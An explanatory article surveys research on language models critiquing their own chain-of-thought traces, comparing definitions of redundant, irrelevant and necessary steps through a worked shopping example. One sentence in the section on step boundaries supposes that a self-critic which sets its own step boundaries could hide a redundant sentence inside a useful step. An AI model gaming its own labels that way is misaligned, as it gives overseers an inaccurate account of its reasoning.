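# Language Models Checking Their Own Reasoning for Redundant and Irrelevant Steps

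## Reasoning steps, self-critique and the reasons to filter

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. At first, users had to ask for these steps or put worked examples in the prompt. Newer "reasoning models" write them unprompted because their developers trained them with rewards for correct answers. The full sequence is called the trace, which can be hundreds of steps long.

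Many of those steps contribute little to the answer. One remedy, known as pruning, is to have a model label each step in the trace as needed, redundant or irrelevant, and delete the redundant and irrelevant ones. A redundant step adds nothing to what the other steps supply. An irrelevant step does not bear on the question, even if it is true. The model that wrote the trace is called the generator, and the model that judges it is called the critic. When one model does both, the procedure is called self-critique.

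Take a small shopping problem. Pens cost $3 and pads cost $5. Ana buys 4 pens and 2 pads and pays with $50. How much change does she get? A model might write six steps:

| Step | Text | Correct | Relevant | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | The pens cost 12. | yes | yes | yes |
| S2 | The pads cost 10. | yes | yes | yes |
| S3 | The shop sells two kinds of item. | yes | no | no |
| S4 | The total is 22. | yes | yes | yes |
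| S5 | Check: 12 + 10 = 22. | yes | yes | no |
| S6 | The change is 28. | yes | yes | yes |

A step is "necessary" here if the written argument would have a gap without it. S3 is true but irrelevant, and S5 repeats S4. The other four steps still lead to 28 without them.

Ana's trace has numbered steps, unlike real traces. The simplest rules for dividing a trace into steps cut it at sentences or blank lines, but Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) warn in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, that such rules can produce steps of uneven size.

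### Writing steps out and splitting questions up

Early evidence that written steps help came from the research group EleutherAI, which tested the 2020 model GPT-3 on nested arithmetic such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1. At the simplest level of nesting, GPT-3 got 15% right when it answered at once and 66% when it wrote out each step. To check whether the longer text merely gave the model more room to compute, the researchers padded the direct version with blank spaces to the same length. Accuracy fell slightly, to 14%, so the improvement came from the content of the steps. The gains shrank as nesting deepened, and at the third level accuracy was 1.6% without the steps and 17% with them. A mistake in a single step often carried through to the final answer.

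A more radical version gives each step to a separate worker. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the research organisation Ought, explains the idea with a thought experiment. It starts with the questions a person could answer in 15 minutes at a computer, then lets that person hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but replies instantly from the person's point of view. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on. Factored cognition means breaking a hard piece of thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks in this way. In Ana's case, one worker prices the pens, another prices the pads, a third adds and a fourth subtracts, and none of them needs to know the whole problem. S3 would answer a question that the solution doesn't depend on.

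Ought wanted this to help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. If people can record their deliberation as small explicit tasks, a machine can learn to imitate them and a person can inspect them.

Putting the idea into practice took a good deal of hand-tuning. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe Ought's workflow, which has five stages:

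1. Start with a minimal split of the task into subtasks.
2. Run it on inputs whose right answers are known.
3. Score the results.
4. Trace each failure to the subtask that caused it.
5. Repair that subtask, often by splitting it further, then return to the second stage.

On held-out papers, accuracy at describing the placebo in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%. Accuracy on questions about language-processing papers rose from 38% to 69%.

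The same team tried an early method similar to step filtering. Their system first selected paragraphs that might contain the answer, then a "pruning" stage assessed the selection as a whole and kept only the paragraphs it judged necessary. On the task of listing a paper's experiments, pruning doubled precision (the share of kept paragraphs that were relevant) from 0.14 to 0.29, but recall (the share of relevant paragraphs that were kept) fell from 0.77 to 0.54. Final accuracy rose from 55% to 60% on that task but fell on two related ones, from 78% to 70% and from 61% to 54%. The system filtered source passages rather than reasoning steps, and the samples were small, but deleting reasoning steps involves the same tradeoff, because a filter strict enough to remove the clutter also removes steps the answer needs.

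Reppert and colleagues also point out that when a model writes one continuous trace, nobody can verify from the text that the steps caused the answer. If a separate call instead receives only the earlier outputs and has no other way to solve the task, those outputs must have been part of the cause. For this reason, other researchers have measured whether question decomposition yields more faithful reasoning.

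### Asking a model to criticise its own output

Self-critique in its modern form goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI. In its critique task, a model is given a question and an answer and writes a comment that points out a flaw in the answer. In related tasks, the model judges whether the answer has any flaws, judges whether a given critique is valid and helpful, and rewrites the answer using the critique. The team trained one model on all of these tasks together, mainly with summaries of short texts. In one example, the model's summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is actually a video game.

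People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. Larger models were generally better at criticising themselves, even though their answers were harder to fault. However, these models were trained on human-written critiques and looked for flaws of any kind in whole answers, so the results do not show that a model can pick out unnecessary steps when it is only prompted to.

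Step-by-step judging was mostly done by process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a trace. They are usually language models with a small extra layer that outputs a number. Developers use the scores to choose the best of several candidate solutions or as a training signal for the generator. Lee and Hockenmaier explain that some of these models are trained on labels for whether each step is correct, and others on estimates of how likely the generator is to reach the right answer from that step onward. Scores from different models can therefore mean quite different things, and the models trained on these estimates did markedly worse at spotting invalid steps.

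In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) train a single model as both generator and critic. The model writes a reasoning step, then a short justification and a label of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, then the next step. After training, a small model's first-try accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 17.5% to 27.9%. It reached the same accuracy with the critiques switched off at answering time, and the training also rewarded correct answers directly, so the gain is weak evidence that the critiques help. The labels cover only correctness, so a perfect critic of this kind would label all six steps in Ana's trace 1 and leave S3 and S5 in place.

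### What there is to gain

The plainest reason to filter is cost, since every token takes computing time and the user waits for it. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured how much of a correct trace the model could have skipped. They stopped the model after its first step, its second, and so on, and forced an answer each time. If k* is the earliest point at which the forced answer is right and N is the number of steps, the redundancy of the trace is

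ρ = 1 − k*/N.

Across four reasoning models and two sets of mathematics problems, average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. When an outside model read the same partial traces and gave the answer, average redundancy ranged from 31% to 60%. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports a similar pattern with cruder cuts, where keeping the first three quarters of the reasoning preserved over 90% of the correct solutions. Incorrect traces contain redundancy too. *APR* (2026) puts the average at 39.8% in correct traces and 42.5% in incorrect ones. Annotators of the benchmark DeltaBench also found part of the reasoning they read useless.

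A high percentage doesn't necessarily mean that most of the steps are idle. Suppose a model is forced to answer after writing only S1 of Ana's trace, and it says 28. Then k* is 1, N is 6 and ρ is 83%, and the measure counts S2 and S4 as redundant along with S3 and S5. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set that Zhai and colleagues tested, the median trace needed only its first step. That suggests the models could often solve the problem with almost no written reasoning. The procedure also requires the right answer in advance to determine where to stop.

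Pruning a finished trace saves no tokens at first, because the trace has already been generated and the critic uses more. It saves tokens later if another call reads the shortened trace or if the model learns from it. In *EvoThink* (2026), the model divides its own trace into units and removes consecutive repeats, and training on the result teaches it to stop once it has reached a conclusion. Models seem unlikely to learn this unaided, because Zhai and colleagues prove that a reward that depends only on the answer never makes it optimal to stop at any finite expected length.

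A second reason to filter is that useless material may cause errors in later steps. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) took 240 traces from two models, all ending in wrong answers, and had a third model mark where a failed approach began. They then had the original model continue from each trace with and without the failed branch. For DeepSeek R1, cutting the first failed branch raised the share of correct continuations from 21% to 29%, and cutting the last one raised it from 10% to 24%. The same cuts raised the other model's share by 8 and 11 points. Replacing the branch with a short summary helped less than deleting it.

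Part of that gain may be a selection effect. All the traces had gone wrong, so going back to an earlier point in any of them would tend to improve the odds, whatever the deleted text contained. The deleted text also consisted of abandoned attempts, not repetition or trivia. Evidence from another study suggests that wordiness itself has little effect on accuracy. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares traces that follow the same plan at different lengths. In ordinary samples from one small reasoning model, longer traces were less accurate (a correlation of −0.25), because harder attempts run longer. With the plan held fixed, the correlation almost disappeared. This suggests that deleting S3 and S5 would make Ana's trace quicker to read but do little for its accuracy.

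The remaining reason to filter is to help human readers. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users a trace with errors in it and asked them to find the errors and their causes. Many called such traces too long, repetitive and badly organised, and several could not connect conclusions to their premises. They wanted shorter traces with the key assumptions and turning points marked. A survey of nine people is weak evidence, though the complaint will be familiar to anyone who has read a raw trace. One participant, however, looked for errors where the model kept repeating itself. Filtering out that repetition would make the trace more pleasant to read but would also remove a clue to where the errors are.

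### Correct, relevant, necessary

Whether a step is correct, whether it is relevant to the question and whether the answer depends on it are separate judgements. S3 is correct but irrelevant, and the answer does not depend on it. S5 is correct and relevant, but the answer does not depend on it either. An incorrect step can still be relevant and affect the answer. If S1 had read "the pens cost 15", the answer would have depended on it and come out as 25. Deleting that step would not fix the trace, because the trace needs the right price in its place.

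Measurements show the same separation. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) mapped which claims depended on which in traces on solved grid puzzles, and checked the claims against the puzzle. The share of correct claims was only moderately related to how tightly the reasoning focused on the solution (a correlation of 0.33). A model's claims could be mostly correct and still include many that the solution didn't need. Conversely, Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which invalid traces with correct final answers were common, reaching 51.8% on olympiad-level problems.

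Necessity is the hardest of the three to judge from the text alone. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had a model finish a geometry problem many times from each point in its trace and recorded how often it reached its original answer. Two steps in that trace look like similar double-checks, but the first left the probability of reaching that answer unchanged, while the second exposed a sign error and raised it from about 52% to about 94%. A critic with a rule against double-checks would have removed both.

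"Necessary" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the written argument needs the step or that the model does. A strong model can price four pens from the question alone, so it would reach 28 without S1, but a reader following the argument would still need that step. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes a related distinction between validity (whether a trace is sound reasoning) and faithfulness (whether it reflects what the model relied on). Repetition may also be useful. Berdoz and colleagues found that traces which restated their claims more often were slightly more focused (a correlation of 0.27), perhaps because a recap keeps the main constraints in view. *ARBOR* (2026) objects that existing methods treat repeated text as useless and don't check the individual step.

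### The critic's blind spots

This is a demanding task for the critic, which in self-critique is the same model that wrote the steps. Saunders and colleagues trained one model for both jobs and saw an advantage in this, because they expected the critic to have any information about mistakes that the generator had. But the critic also lacks any information the generator lacks. Suppose the model takes $5 to be the price of both pads together. It writes that the pads cost 5, then reads the question the same way when critiquing the step and passes it. Something similar could happen when the critic judges whether a step is necessary. A model trained to double-check sums may accept S5 as good practice. Saunders and colleagues did not measure how often the generator and critic fail together, but they did find signs that models could recognise flawed answers without being able to describe the flaw.

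A model's familiarity with its own reasoning can also lead it to cut too much. In truncation experiments by Zhai and colleagues, one Qwen3 model could do without 91% of its own steps on competition problems, while the outside reader could do without only 31% of them. For DeepSeek R1, the gap was about 11 percentage points. The models weren't asked to label steps, so these figures don't directly measure self-critique. But if a self-critic judges steps by what it could reconstruct itself, it may remove ones that other readers need. Using a different model as the judge avoids this familiarity but doesn't guarantee good judgments. Du and colleagues found that outside judges also fell well short of the best achievable score at identifying the steps that counted.

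## What counts as a redundant or irrelevant step

Researchers use several definitions of an unnecessary step. A step can be unnecessary because it repeats an earlier step, because no later step uses its result, because the argument holds without it, or because it doesn't change the model's chance of reaching its answer. Even in a trace as short as Ana's, which steps count as unnecessary depends on the definition.

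A step is redundant in relation to other steps, but irrelevant in relation to the question. S5 is redundant only because S4 already gives the total, which S5 would supply if S4 were missing. S3 would stay irrelevant whatever the other steps contained, unless the question changed, for example to include a discount for customers who buy two kinds of item.

### Repetition

The narrowest definition covers only steps that restate something already in the trace. *CoTJudger* (2026) has a judge model search for pairs of steps in which the later one rewords or slightly expands the earlier one without adding key meaning. The judge should probably not mark a step that produces a new intermediate result. Under this definition, S5 is removed because it repeats S4. The other five steps stay, including S3, since no earlier step mentions kinds of item.

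*CoTJudger* also allows each step to repeat only one earlier step. This keeps the labels simple, but a recap such as "the pens cost 12, the pads cost 10, so the total is 22" draws on three earlier steps, so no single one matches it.

In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) use a broader criterion and count a step as unnecessary if it makes no new progress. They inserted five kinds of valid but unneeded step into solutions of grade-school problems: copies, paraphrases, circular reasoning, irrelevant remarks and steps that split one move into tiny pieces. In Ana's case, the last kind might read "one pen costs 3, two pens cost 6, three pens cost 9". Each piece contains a new number, so a judge looking for repetition would probably keep it, although the price of four pens follows directly from the question. Whether such a step is clutter depends on the reader, and Lee and Yu note that people's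 judgements of necessity are often subjective.

### Structural use

Another approach is to ask what happens to a step's result. Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020), in *Text Modular Networks*, built a system that answers a hard question by putting simpler ones to existing models and a calculator. Asked how many years an industry took to rebound, it finds the year of the rebound (2003) and the year the decline began (2002), then subtracts. To train it, the team generated many candidate decompositions and filtered out the bad ones, partly by counting unused answers:

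ν(u) = the number of answers in decomposition u that share no word with any later sub-question or with the final answer.

The team kept a decomposition only if its ν was 0 and its vocabulary was close to the original question's. A short program can do the count by matching words, so no judge is needed.

Suppose we split Ana's problem into sub-questions. One of them, "How many kinds of item does the shop sell?", has the answer 2, which appears in no later sub-question, so ν is 1 and the filter rejects the decomposition. Word matching is a crude test, though. If that sub-question had come first, the filter would have missed it, because its answer would have matched the "2" in "What do 2 pads cost?" The filter misses the check in S5 even without reordering, because the check's answer, 22, appears in "What is 50 − 22?"

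In *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model draw the links instead. It marks a link as support if the later step requires the earlier one, as context if the earlier step helps but isn't necessary, and as restatement if the later step only repeats the earlier one. Credit then passes backwards from the final answer, which starts with 1, and each step divides its credit among the steps it draws on. Support links carry the most credit, context links carry less and restatement links carry none. In Ana's trace, S6 receives 1 and passes it all to S4, which gives half each to S1 and S2. S3 and S5 receive nothing because they are "dead ends", steps with no path to the answer.

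The result depends on which annotator links the steps. An annotator who decides that S6 depends on both S4 and S5 would give S5 half the credit. When three annotator models labelled the same traces from a small mathematics model, the share of steps labelled as dead ends was 23.7%, 26.4% and 29.1%.

A wrong step, such as a mistaken price for the pens, also gets credit when later steps rely on it. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second score, which measures how much each step raises or lowers the model's probability of the correct answer.

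### Logical necessity

A step can use an earlier result without needing it. For example, a solution might keep running totals for one, two and three pens. Each total counts as used because it feeds into the next line, but the argument still holds without them. Logical necessity is a stricter requirement, under which a step counts only if the solution fails without it.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) defines this precisely. A step's support is a set of earlier steps that, together with the question, is enough to derive it, but would not be enough if any step were removed from the set. The support of S6 is {S4}, and the support of S4 is {S1, S2}. S1 and S2 follow from the question alone. Steps on a chain of supports ending at the answer are "answer-reaching", and the rest, here S3 and S5, are "off-path".

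Whether a step is redundant depends on how large a jump counts as a single derivation. The change of 28 follows from the question alone, since 50 − (4 × 3 + 2 × 5) = 28. If that calculation counts as one step, none of the intermediate steps are needed. Liu and colleagues require each step to be "locally derivable", and in practice a language model decides which steps qualify.

A step can have more than one support. S5 also contains the total, so {S5} supports S6 just as well as {S4} does. Either step can be removed, but not both, and a filter that tests each step separately and deletes every step it finds unnecessary would remove both. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) avoids this problem by looking for a set of steps that is sufficient for the answer and contains nothing unneeded.

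### Effect on the model

The definitions so far concern the written argument. Du and colleagues instead measure what a step does to the model that wrote it, using a quantity from reinforcement learning called advantage:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The state s is the question plus all the steps written so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model reaches a chosen answer if it continues from s, and Q(s,a) is the same probability after a is added. Comparing the two shows whether the step helped, if the chosen answer is the correct one, or whether it affected the model's behaviour, if the chosen answer is the one the model originally gave. Researchers estimate both probabilities by sampling many continuations.

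Suppose a weak model reaches 28 in 60% of its continuations from the question alone and in 75% after writing S1. The advantage of S1 is then 0.15. A step that gives the wrong price for the pens would have a negative advantage if 28 is the chosen answer.

The state after one step is the state before the next, so the advantages along a trace add up to the final value minus the starting value. If the chosen answer is the one the model gave, the final value is 1 and the advantages add up to 1 − V(start). For a strong model that already reaches 28 in 98% of attempts, that total is only 0.02. Steps on easy problems therefore tend to have almost no advantage, even when they are sound.

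Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the probability that the response ends correctly by more than 0.1. With thinking mode off, their models nearly always wrote at least one such step on hard competition problems, and less often on easier sets. With thinking mode off in the smallest model, 24% of responses were more likely than not to end correctly at every point. Switching it on raised that share to 61%. Much of the improvement was therefore present before the model had written anything.

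### Cutting from the end

Zhai and colleagues' truncation measure, ρ, also concerns the effect on the model, but it treats the trailing steps that the model can do without as a single block. The team drew three traces per problem from each of four open reasoning models, using 60 grade-school problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 150 competition problems from MATH-500. The measure applies only to the 1,880 of 2,520 traces that ended in a correct answer.

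| Model | Grade-school problems | Competition problems | Easiest competition level | Hardest competition level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 91.0% | 94.7% | 84.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 61.3% | 73.1% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 90.9% | 93.9% | 82.6% |

On harder problems, less of the reasoning can be cut. DeepSeek-R1 needed its first 1.6 steps on average at the easiest level and its first 19 at the hardest. Individual traces ranged from one about the domain of a logarithm, where the first of 86 steps was enough, to a conversion between number bases that needed all 45 of its steps.

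The shortest trace that Zhai and colleagues report testing had one step, so the model may have been able to solve a problem solved "after one step" without writing anything. The measure also removes steps only from the end. If a weak model needs S1 to S4 before it can answer 28, ρ is 1 − 4/6, or 33%. S3 counts as needed because it comes before the cut, and S6, which states the answer, counts as redundant. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that steps with little influence on the answer are often interleaved with the few that have a real effect, so truncation can't separate them.

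Zhai and colleagues also deleted single steps from anywhere in the trace. The answer changed after only 80 of 8,507 deletions on competition problems and 125 of 3,042 on grade-school ones. This does not mean that 96 to 99% of the steps could be removed together, because S4 and S5 can each replace the other, and most deletions leave intact the end of the trace, where the answer usually appears. For QwQ-32B, the last twentieth of the trace was always enough to recover the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports the same difficulty, since the model could still recover the answer from the other important steps after one was changed.

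### Where the definitions disagree

For a strong model that can solve Ana's problem from any point, the four definitions give these verdicts:

| Step | Repetition | Structural use | Logical necessity | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | keep | keep | keep | cut |
| S2 | keep | keep | keep | cut |
| S3 | keep | cut | cut | cut |
| S4 | keep | keep | keep | cut |
| S5 | cut | cut | cut | cut |
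| S6 | keep | keep | keep | cut |

The last column follows from the formula, though it looks absurd as editing advice. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression built from true and false values. The solution requires the value of each part, but a strong model reaches the right result from any point in the trace, so the step that works out a part has zero advantage. They don't regard this as a flaw, because the step didn't change the model's chance of reaching the right result.

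One reason is that the model can regenerate deleted content. If someone removes S1, the model may still work out the price of the pens while adding up the total. *Thought Branches* (2025) calls this resilience. Its basic test replaces a sentence with one of different meaning, lets the model continue and compares the answers. A stricter version counts only continuations in which the original content never reappears. S1 could have no effect in the basic test but a large effect in the stricter one, which comes closer to measuring logical necessity.

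Self-checks can produce the opposite disagreement. In the geometry trace that Du and colleagues studied, a double-check made the model's answer far more likely, even though the step contained only a suspicion about the coordinates of one point. Because the step derived nothing, a critic looking for new results could easily have cut it.

A check's value depends on its result. If S4 had given the total as 23, the sum in S5 would have exposed the mistake, but because S4 was right, S5 looks redundant. The labelling prompt in *ATTNPO* (2026) relies on this hindsight by telling the judge that the final answer is correct and that extra verification of correct reasoning is usually redundant. That is reasonable for editing a finished trace, but it is a poor guide to whether the model should have checked, because the model had not yet verified the total.

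Liu and colleagues measured how much a model's earlier steps change the probabilities of what it writes next, and compared this dependence with the logical structure of the reasoning. For one Qwen3 model on competition problems, about 3% of the final answer's dependence was on steps it did not logically need, but across the whole trace the figure was about 18%. On questions that combine facts from several documents, the figures were about 5% and 26%. Logically unneeded steps therefore influence the intermediate text more than the answer. When the team removed all steps off the logical path to the answer and had the model answer again, accuracy moved by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. So logical necessity seems to be a fair guide to which steps can be deleted without hurting average accuracy, at least on these tasks, though individual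 answers may have changed.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

All four definitions assume that the trace is already divided into steps, but the literature has no agreed definition of a step, and different divisions produce different labels. *TRACES* (2026) lists four common ways to divide a trace: by token or sentence, by paragraph, by special markers or changes in the model's uncertainty, and by asking a model to do it.

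Ana's trace has two removable steps, S3 and S5, when each sentence counts as a step. If the model had written the trace as two paragraphs, S1 to S3 and S4 to S6, each paragraph would contain something the solution needs. A critic that labels paragraphs would therefore keep both, including S3 and S5. *ATTNPO* has a separate label, "uncertain", for steps that mix necessary and redundant content. Dividing a trace into larger steps will usually create more of these mixed steps.

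Measured redundancy can depend heavily on what counts as one step. Zhai and colleagues split a trace at blank lines and before words such as "Wait" or "So", then merge any piece shorter than 12 words into the one before. Every step in Ana's trace is shorter than that, so the whole trace would become a single step with 0% redundancy. Real traces have longer passages. When the team varied the merging threshold from 6 to 24 words for DeepSeek-R1 on competition problems, redundancy stayed between 75.7% and 76.3%. The exact threshold therefore seems to matter little in that range, but this test doesn't cover splitting by sentence or by whole section. The figures are also about seven points above the 69.0% that the same paper reports for that model and benchmark.

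Large units also cause a problem for advantage, because opposite effects within a unit cancel. If one sentence contains an error that lowers the value by 0.5 and the next sentence corrects it, a paragraph containing both has an advantage of zero, and the critic would detect neither the error nor the correction.

Smaller units also have drawbacks. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorts reasoning into kinds of mental process, and 82.2% of the reasoning paragraphs contained exactly one kind. In a sample of 100 traces, switching from paragraphs to sentences raised the share of single-kind units from 73.2% to 89.0%, but it also raised the average number of units to label per trace from 111.7 to 182.3. The mix of labels shifted slightly, with more derivation and less organising of information, because long derivations broke into many sentences. Sentences can also be too small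 to judge alone, such as "Let me check that", which means little without the calculation that follows.

*StepWiser* (2025) therefore trains the model to divide its own trace into complete logical moves, which gives fewer and more informative steps than cutting at blank lines. A complete move seems the best unit for labelling because a judge can assess what it contributed. In self-critique, however, the model chooses both the boundaries and the labels, so it could hide a redundant sentence inside a useful move.

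### Matching the definition to the purpose

The truncation measure is the most direct way to save computing time while a model is answering, because it estimates how early the model could have stopped. For training a model to write shorter traces, there is better support for structural use, which measures whether later steps use a given step. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model with both of their scores and reached an average accuracy of 81.9% with 352 tokens per answer. Removing the structural score lowered accuracy to 78.3% and raised length to 459 tokens. Removing the score for progress towards the correct answer had a smaller effect, giving 81.3% accuracy and 370 tokens.

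Repetition and logical necessity are the better criteria for a human reader, who wants an argument without gaps. How big a jump between steps is acceptable should then depend on the reader, since a schoolchild may want the price of the pens spelled out where an accountant may not.

Explaining a model's behaviour requires measuring how a step affects the model. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 descriptions of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer of each was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with only 15% when the prompt included a suggested answer. The hint had largely settled the answer before the reasoning began, so the reasoning changed little.

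Judging steps by their effect also picks out different steps from the ones a reader might choose. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that sentences which plan the work or deal with uncertainty influenced the answer more than sentences which calculate or recall facts. Du and colleagues also found that steps dealing with uncertainty were influential, but in correct traces from their small reasoning model, calculation was also among the types most often consequential. The ranking of types probably depends on the model and the measure.

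A critic can judge repetition, use and logical necessity by reading the trace, but observing a step's effect on the model requires running the model again. Asking which steps "mattered" leaves the critic to choose among all four meanings. It is safer to ask whether a step repeats an earlier one, whether a later step uses it, or whether the argument would have a gap without it.

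## Writing the prompt that labels the steps

A labelling prompt determines how much of the trace the critic receives, how many steps it labels at once, which labels it may use, and whether it must identify the step that a redundant step repeats. Changing any of these can change the label a step gets.

*ATTNPO* and *CoTJudger* contain prompts for labelling finished traces. In *RISE* (He, He and colleagues, 2025), the model instead criticises its steps while it is still working. The task is multi-hop question answering, where the answer combines facts from several sources. The model writes a sub-question, looks up documents, answers it and judges whether the result helps with the main question. If not, the model sets the result aside, goes back to the last accepted sub-question and tries another.

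| Prompt | What the critic sees | What it judges in one call | Labels | Must name the repeated step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ATTNPO* | Question, whole trace, a note that the answer is correct | Every step | Necessary, redundant, uncertain | No |
| *CoTJudger* | Question, whole trace, a category for each step | All pairs of steps | Repeats an earlier step or doesn't | Yes |
| He and colleagues | Question, earlier sub-questions and their answers | The current sub-question and answer | True (keep), false (drop) | No |

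### What the critic can see

A critic given only the question and one step can roughly judge whether the step is relevant. It also needs the earlier steps to detect repetition and the later steps to check whether anything uses the step's result.

In He and colleagues' system, the critic judges each step before the later ones exist, so it has to predict what will be useful. The prompt counts even indirect context or background as relevant, which favours keeping doubtful steps, so S3 could easily be kept.

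In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) show the critic up to three steps on either side of the one it judges. This keeps the prompt short, but in a trace of several hundred steps, a step may repeat an earlier one that is far outside this window.

The *ATTNPO* critic can assume the final answer is correct because the team labelled only correct traces, but that assumption is unsafe when a model criticises a new answer, which may be wrong. If a wrong price for the pens led to 25 in change, a critic told that 25 is correct might accept the price and dismiss any later doubt about it as needless reflection.

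### One step, a pair or the whole trace

Judging the whole trace in one call takes little compute, and it lets the critic detect that S4 and S5 overlap and keep one of them. But the critic then has to label every step of a trace that may be very long. *CoTJudger* uses a separate prompt to sort steps into categories, which includes an explicit instruction not to skip or misplace any.

Judging pairs separately takes many calls when the trace is long. A trace of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for Ana's six steps but 4,950 for a trace of 100. *CoTJudger* instead asks for a list of all repeating pairs in a single call.

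Besides looking for repetition, *CoTJudger* uses another prompt to identify which earlier step each checking step refers to and whether it confirms or rejects that step. A program then draws the trace as a graph, with links that bypass rejected steps and checks that confirm earlier steps. It lists the routes from the question to a correct answer, shortest first, and GPT-5 reads them in that order until it finds one whose steps are enough to derive the answer. Steps off that route count as redundant. In Ana's trace, S5 confirms S4, so a link runs straight from S4 to S6. If the category prompt marks S3 as irrelevant, the route is S1, S2, S4, S6.

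Across 21 models, the average share of steps off the route ranged from 33% for Gemini-3-Pro to 87% for Qwen3-Max. Differences in step size may explain part of that gap. Dividing the reported token counts by the step counts gives about 390 tokens per step for Gemini-3-Pro and 38 for Qwen3-Max. A large step can contain redundant sentences that the measure does not count.

Another option is to skip the labels and have a model rewrite the trace. Under the extraction prompt in *ODSA* (2026), the model should write a short numbered chain with only the steps the answer depends on. It should keep an abandoned attempt only if ruling it out is part of the argument. It should also merge routine calculations into the step that uses them, so S1 and S2 might become part of S4. The result should be easy to read, but it doesn't record which original steps the model dropped or why.

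### Which labels to allow

*ATTNPO* defines "redundant" broadly, to cover checks of reasoning that was already right, repetitive reflection, a second derivation of a correct answer, and wrong statements that don't advance the solution. "Necessary" covers planning, calculating, recalling facts, stating the final answer, and checks that catch an error or supply a missing justification.

The prompt has no label for irrelevance. S3 would probably be labeled redundant because it doesn't advance the solution, and S5 would get the same label for checking a correct sum. The prompt from He and colleagues has the model check for redundancy first and relevance second, but the output is "false" if a step fails either check. The difference between redundancy and irrelevance matters when deleting steps, because only the deletion of a redundant step depends on another step staying in the trace.

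A two-way label also forces a decision on borderline steps. He and colleagues tell the critic to keep anything that helps even indirectly. *ATTNPO* allows "uncertain", but uses it for three different situations:

- The step mixes necessary and redundant content.
- The step explores something relevant and new, but off the main line of reasoning.
- The critic can't decide.

A single "uncertain" label doesn't distinguish steps that mix needed and unneeded content, which need splitting, from steps the critic can't decide on, which need a second opinion. If the labels will determine which steps are deleted, the safe rule is to keep every uncertain step, but then a critic that overuses the label leaves little to prune.

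Scores are a poor substitute for step labels, because a low score doesn't identify the sub-question to delete. He and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare pairs of decompositions and grade each from 1 to 5 on conciseness, "rationality" (closeness to the main question), order and focus on the goal. GPT-4o preferred the decompositions from each new round of training to those from the round before. The criteria overlap, since conciseness and focus both penalise redundant sub-questions.

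Prompts also differ in the order of their output. The *ATTNPO* prompt asks for a reason for every step before it asks for any labels, while *CoTJudger*'s format for repeated pairs puts the step numbers before the explanation. An explanation written after the verdict can't influence it, although a reasoning model may have compared the steps before it began the output.

### Naming the repeated step

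*CoTJudger*'s critic must give the numbers of the earlier step and the step that repeats it, along with an explanation. A person can then compare the two steps, and a program can reject any pair in which the supposed original comes later. With *ATTNPO*, a reader has to use the written reason to find the original step.

Models may be worse at identifying the relevant step than at giving a verdict. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model judged whether solutions met the items on a marking scheme and named the step most closely connected to each item. Two of the researchers did the same for 664 items. The model agreed with them on 89.3% of the verdicts and, when both named a step, chose the same one 80.7% of the time. This suggests that step numbers need checking as well as verdicts, although the task wasn't to find repetition.

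*CoTJudger* also shows the critic a category for each step, which GPT-5 assigned in an earlier call, and tells it to check steps in the repetition category especially carefully. This probably helps in a long trace, but a mistake in the earlier call can carry over into the critic's judgment.

### How far people agree with the labels

*ATTNPO*, *CoTJudger* and *RISE* don't report how often their step labels match human ones. *ATTNPO* measures agreement among three language models using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha was 0.59 on traces from a small reasoning model and 0.64 on traces from a larger one. *ATTNPO* kept only the steps on which all three models agreed.

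This moderate agreement was measured on fairly easy questions, which the small model answered correctly at least 87.5% of the time. The team avoided harder questions because exploratory steps in those solutions can look redundant but still contribute to the answer. Agreement would probably be lower on the long, difficult traces that people most want to shorten.

The evidence for *CoTJudger* mainly shows that it is consistent. Its step categories matched across three runs on the same traces with a score of 92.1%, but they could still be wrong, since a critic that called every check redundant would also be consistent. In another test, GPT-5 rewrote the shortest routes as fluent text with the final answer hidden, and the original models reached the same answer from that text 95.1% of the time. The routes were therefore usually sufficient, but a strong model might have reached many of the answers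 without them.

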